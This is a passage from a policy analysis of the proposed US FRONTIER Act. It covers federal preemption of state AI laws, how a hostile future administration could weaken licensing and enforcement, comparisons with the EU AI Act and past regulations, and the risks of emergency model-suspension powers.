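The other weakness is that a federal suit takes precedence. When the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops and can restart only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. This protects companies from defending the same case twice. But an administration friendly to the company could file its own suit, settle for a small sum through a court judgment and end the state's case. Something similar happened to the rule that made college owners sign for their colleges' debts, when the Department settled with a college that wanted the rule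 eliminated.

### What states give up

The June draft would have displaced more state law than its sponsors seemed to expect. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said it would displace a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Bullock thought courts would find that it also displaced parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement law, because they would consider a law's effect on development as well as its wording. He worried more about the laws it would stop states from passing between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny.

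The FRONTIER Act covers only outside audits, incident reports, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risks. States keep their power over child safety, general consumer protection and their own use of AI. But for frontier developers, those three subjects are most of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate.

The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on these subjects, so a state might argue that duties already in force are not new. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says the bill aims for a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules, which suggests the sponsors mean to displace existing laws too.

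The bigger change is that the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years. State law would also stay blocked even if Commerce licensed no verifiers and the Justice Department brought no cases.

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor that states have set into "a federal ceiling". The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, though on fewer subjects. Congress could address this objection by setting a minimum and letting states go further. But companies would then face several sets of rules, which they most want to avoid. A compromise would let state laws apply again if, for example, no licensed verifier existed by a certain date. A court could check that without judging how hard federal officials were trying.

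### A new administration in 2029

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act unchanged and it becomes law on July 1, 2027. The Commerce Department writes its rules by the December 28 deadline. Large developers publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors by July 1, 2028. Commerce licenses the first verifier on October 1, 2028, so very large developers have until October 2029 to hire one. A president who opposes the law takes office on January 20, 2029, without the 60 Senate votes needed to repeal it.

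The new administration could act in this order:

1. In January it appoints a new under secretary, who grants no more licenses. The Justice Department stops suing developers. Neither decision needs a proposal or public comments.
2. In the spring Commerce revokes the one existing license. The bill makes it revoke a license when new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete, which is easy to claim in a field that changes every few months. The verifier can sue, as the cosmetology schools did in 2017, but in October the developers may have nobody to hire.
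3. Commerce also proposes weaker minimum requirements for frameworks and higher thresholds. It must take comments and give reasons, but it doesn't have to convene negotiators or follow the master calendar that governs student aid. If it finishes the threshold rule by autumn, the higher limits take effect 180 days later, in the spring of 2030.

Developers would still have to publish frameworks and follow them, report on new models and pay for yearly audits. If an audit showed that a company had ignored its own framework, California could sue, provided the state had opted in while Commerce was still cooperating. The administration would then have to decide whether to take over the case and settle it, and that decision would at least be public.

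California could not fall back on its own law, SB 53. Under the June draft, the freeze on state laws would have ended in July 2030, about a year and a half into the new presidency. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would last until Congress changed the law.

The FRONTIER Act would probably keep its disclosures but lose its strictest check after a change of government. The 2014 gainful employment rule did worse, since it produced no new scores under the first Trump administration.

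A president elected in 2032 could start licensing verifiers again without a vote in Congress. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would treat the law as a priority even now, but he similarly thinks an unused legal power is worth having in case events soon make officials want it. Those officials might be unable to lower the thresholds once they have been raised, since the bill gives them no clear power to do so.

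Amodei's proposals would shift some of this risk. If developers could not release a model until the government had tested it, an administration that did no testing would stop every release, and the companies would demand that testing resume. Officials could still approve everything after a token test. If developers could instead release any model that officials had not blocked, an administration could in effect repeal the rule by doing nothing. The waiting period needs no license or approval, but it applies to work inside the company, so outsiders could tell whether a developer had kept to it only if evaluators or employees were able to report what they saw.

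### How well statutes have lasted

The European Union's AI Act shows that putting a rule in a statute does not by itself protect it from delay. The Act became law in 2024 and puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Gaikwad and colleagues report that European legislators have since postponed them to December 2, 2027. The law is still in force, but people affected by these systems will wait 16 months longer for its protection.

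The delay at least happened openly, because legislators had to amend the law, whereas the US Education Department postponed its college rules by notice. But it shows that a statute with a distant start date is vulnerable to change before it takes effect. Legislators replaced Colorado's first AI law, another statute, before it applied to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would leave a year before its frameworks and audits became compulsory, and longer for verifiers, which would give opponents time to seek similar changes.

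Gaikwad and colleagues compare what happened to several kinds of AI protection in the United States, Europe and Canada. They conclude that rights written into statutes take longer to establish than rights created by officials, but are harder to revoke. The US government's AI policy partly fits this pattern. When the White House budget office replaced its AI memo in April 2025, it dropped both the duty to notify people affected by AI and the opt-outs.

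In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to publish lists of their own AI systems. The lists have lasted through Biden's presidency and into Trump's second term, even though they began as an executive order, the weakest legal form. They probably survived because they are useful to whoever runs the government and burden no company. Biden's requirement that developers report to the government also gave officials information, but it burdened companies and did not survive.

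The study's evidence on durability is thin because it mainly examines North Carolina and discusses the other cases briefly. Its distinction between a duty on an agency and a right that a person can invoke is more useful. North Carolina's policy tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it explicitly creates no enforceable right. The FRONTIER Act's duties are stronger because they fall on companies, but only governments can sue to enforce them. If neither the Justice Department nor the states chose to sue, a person worried about a dangerous model could not bring a case under the bill.

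### When the next government has bad aims

A rule that officials can't easily abandon may also be one they can misuse. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) studies this risk with a mathematical model of governments that use AI in their own administration.

In Peterson's model, one government sets up safeguards and adopts AI to help make decisions, and a successor, who may be an autocrat, inherits the system. Many government actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. To make AI decisions defensible, officials turn vague laws into fixed checks that either pass an action or flag it. These checks catch blatant abuse, but they also let the successor try variations of a doubtful action until one passes, then repeat it on a large scale with its paperwork in order. In a traditional agency, the successor would have to persuade many human officials, some of whom might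 refuse or talk to the press.

In the model, stricter and more uniform checks at first make abuse harder. Once they have deterred blatant abuse, making them still more uniform can increase the danger, because insiders can more easily learn what the checks will let through. Peterson argues for limiting how freely insiders can probe audits and standard procedures, not for abandoning them. The result is theoretical and concerns governments' own use of AI. Rules for AI companies share only part of the problem, in that officials who wanted to favor a company could also learn which checks it had to pass.

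The FRONTIER Act poses a more direct danger. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and prison for people who willfully disobeyed. A provisional order could take effect before the secretary made a full finding and, if the risk seemed urgent enough, before the company could respond. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the secretary issued a final order. An administration that wanted to punish a critic could therefore keep the critic's main product off the market for up to 45 days, a long time in this industry.

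The sponsors limited the secretary's power. The company could get a hearing within weeks. The secretary would have to tell Congress within three days and could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding, and a federal court could strike it down. Anthropic had no such process when Commerce forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

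The bill would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model based on imminent catastrophic risk. That ban would have covered the Fable order if Commerce had based it on such a risk. An administration could still give a different reason, as the Defense Department did when it called Anthropic a "supply chain risk".
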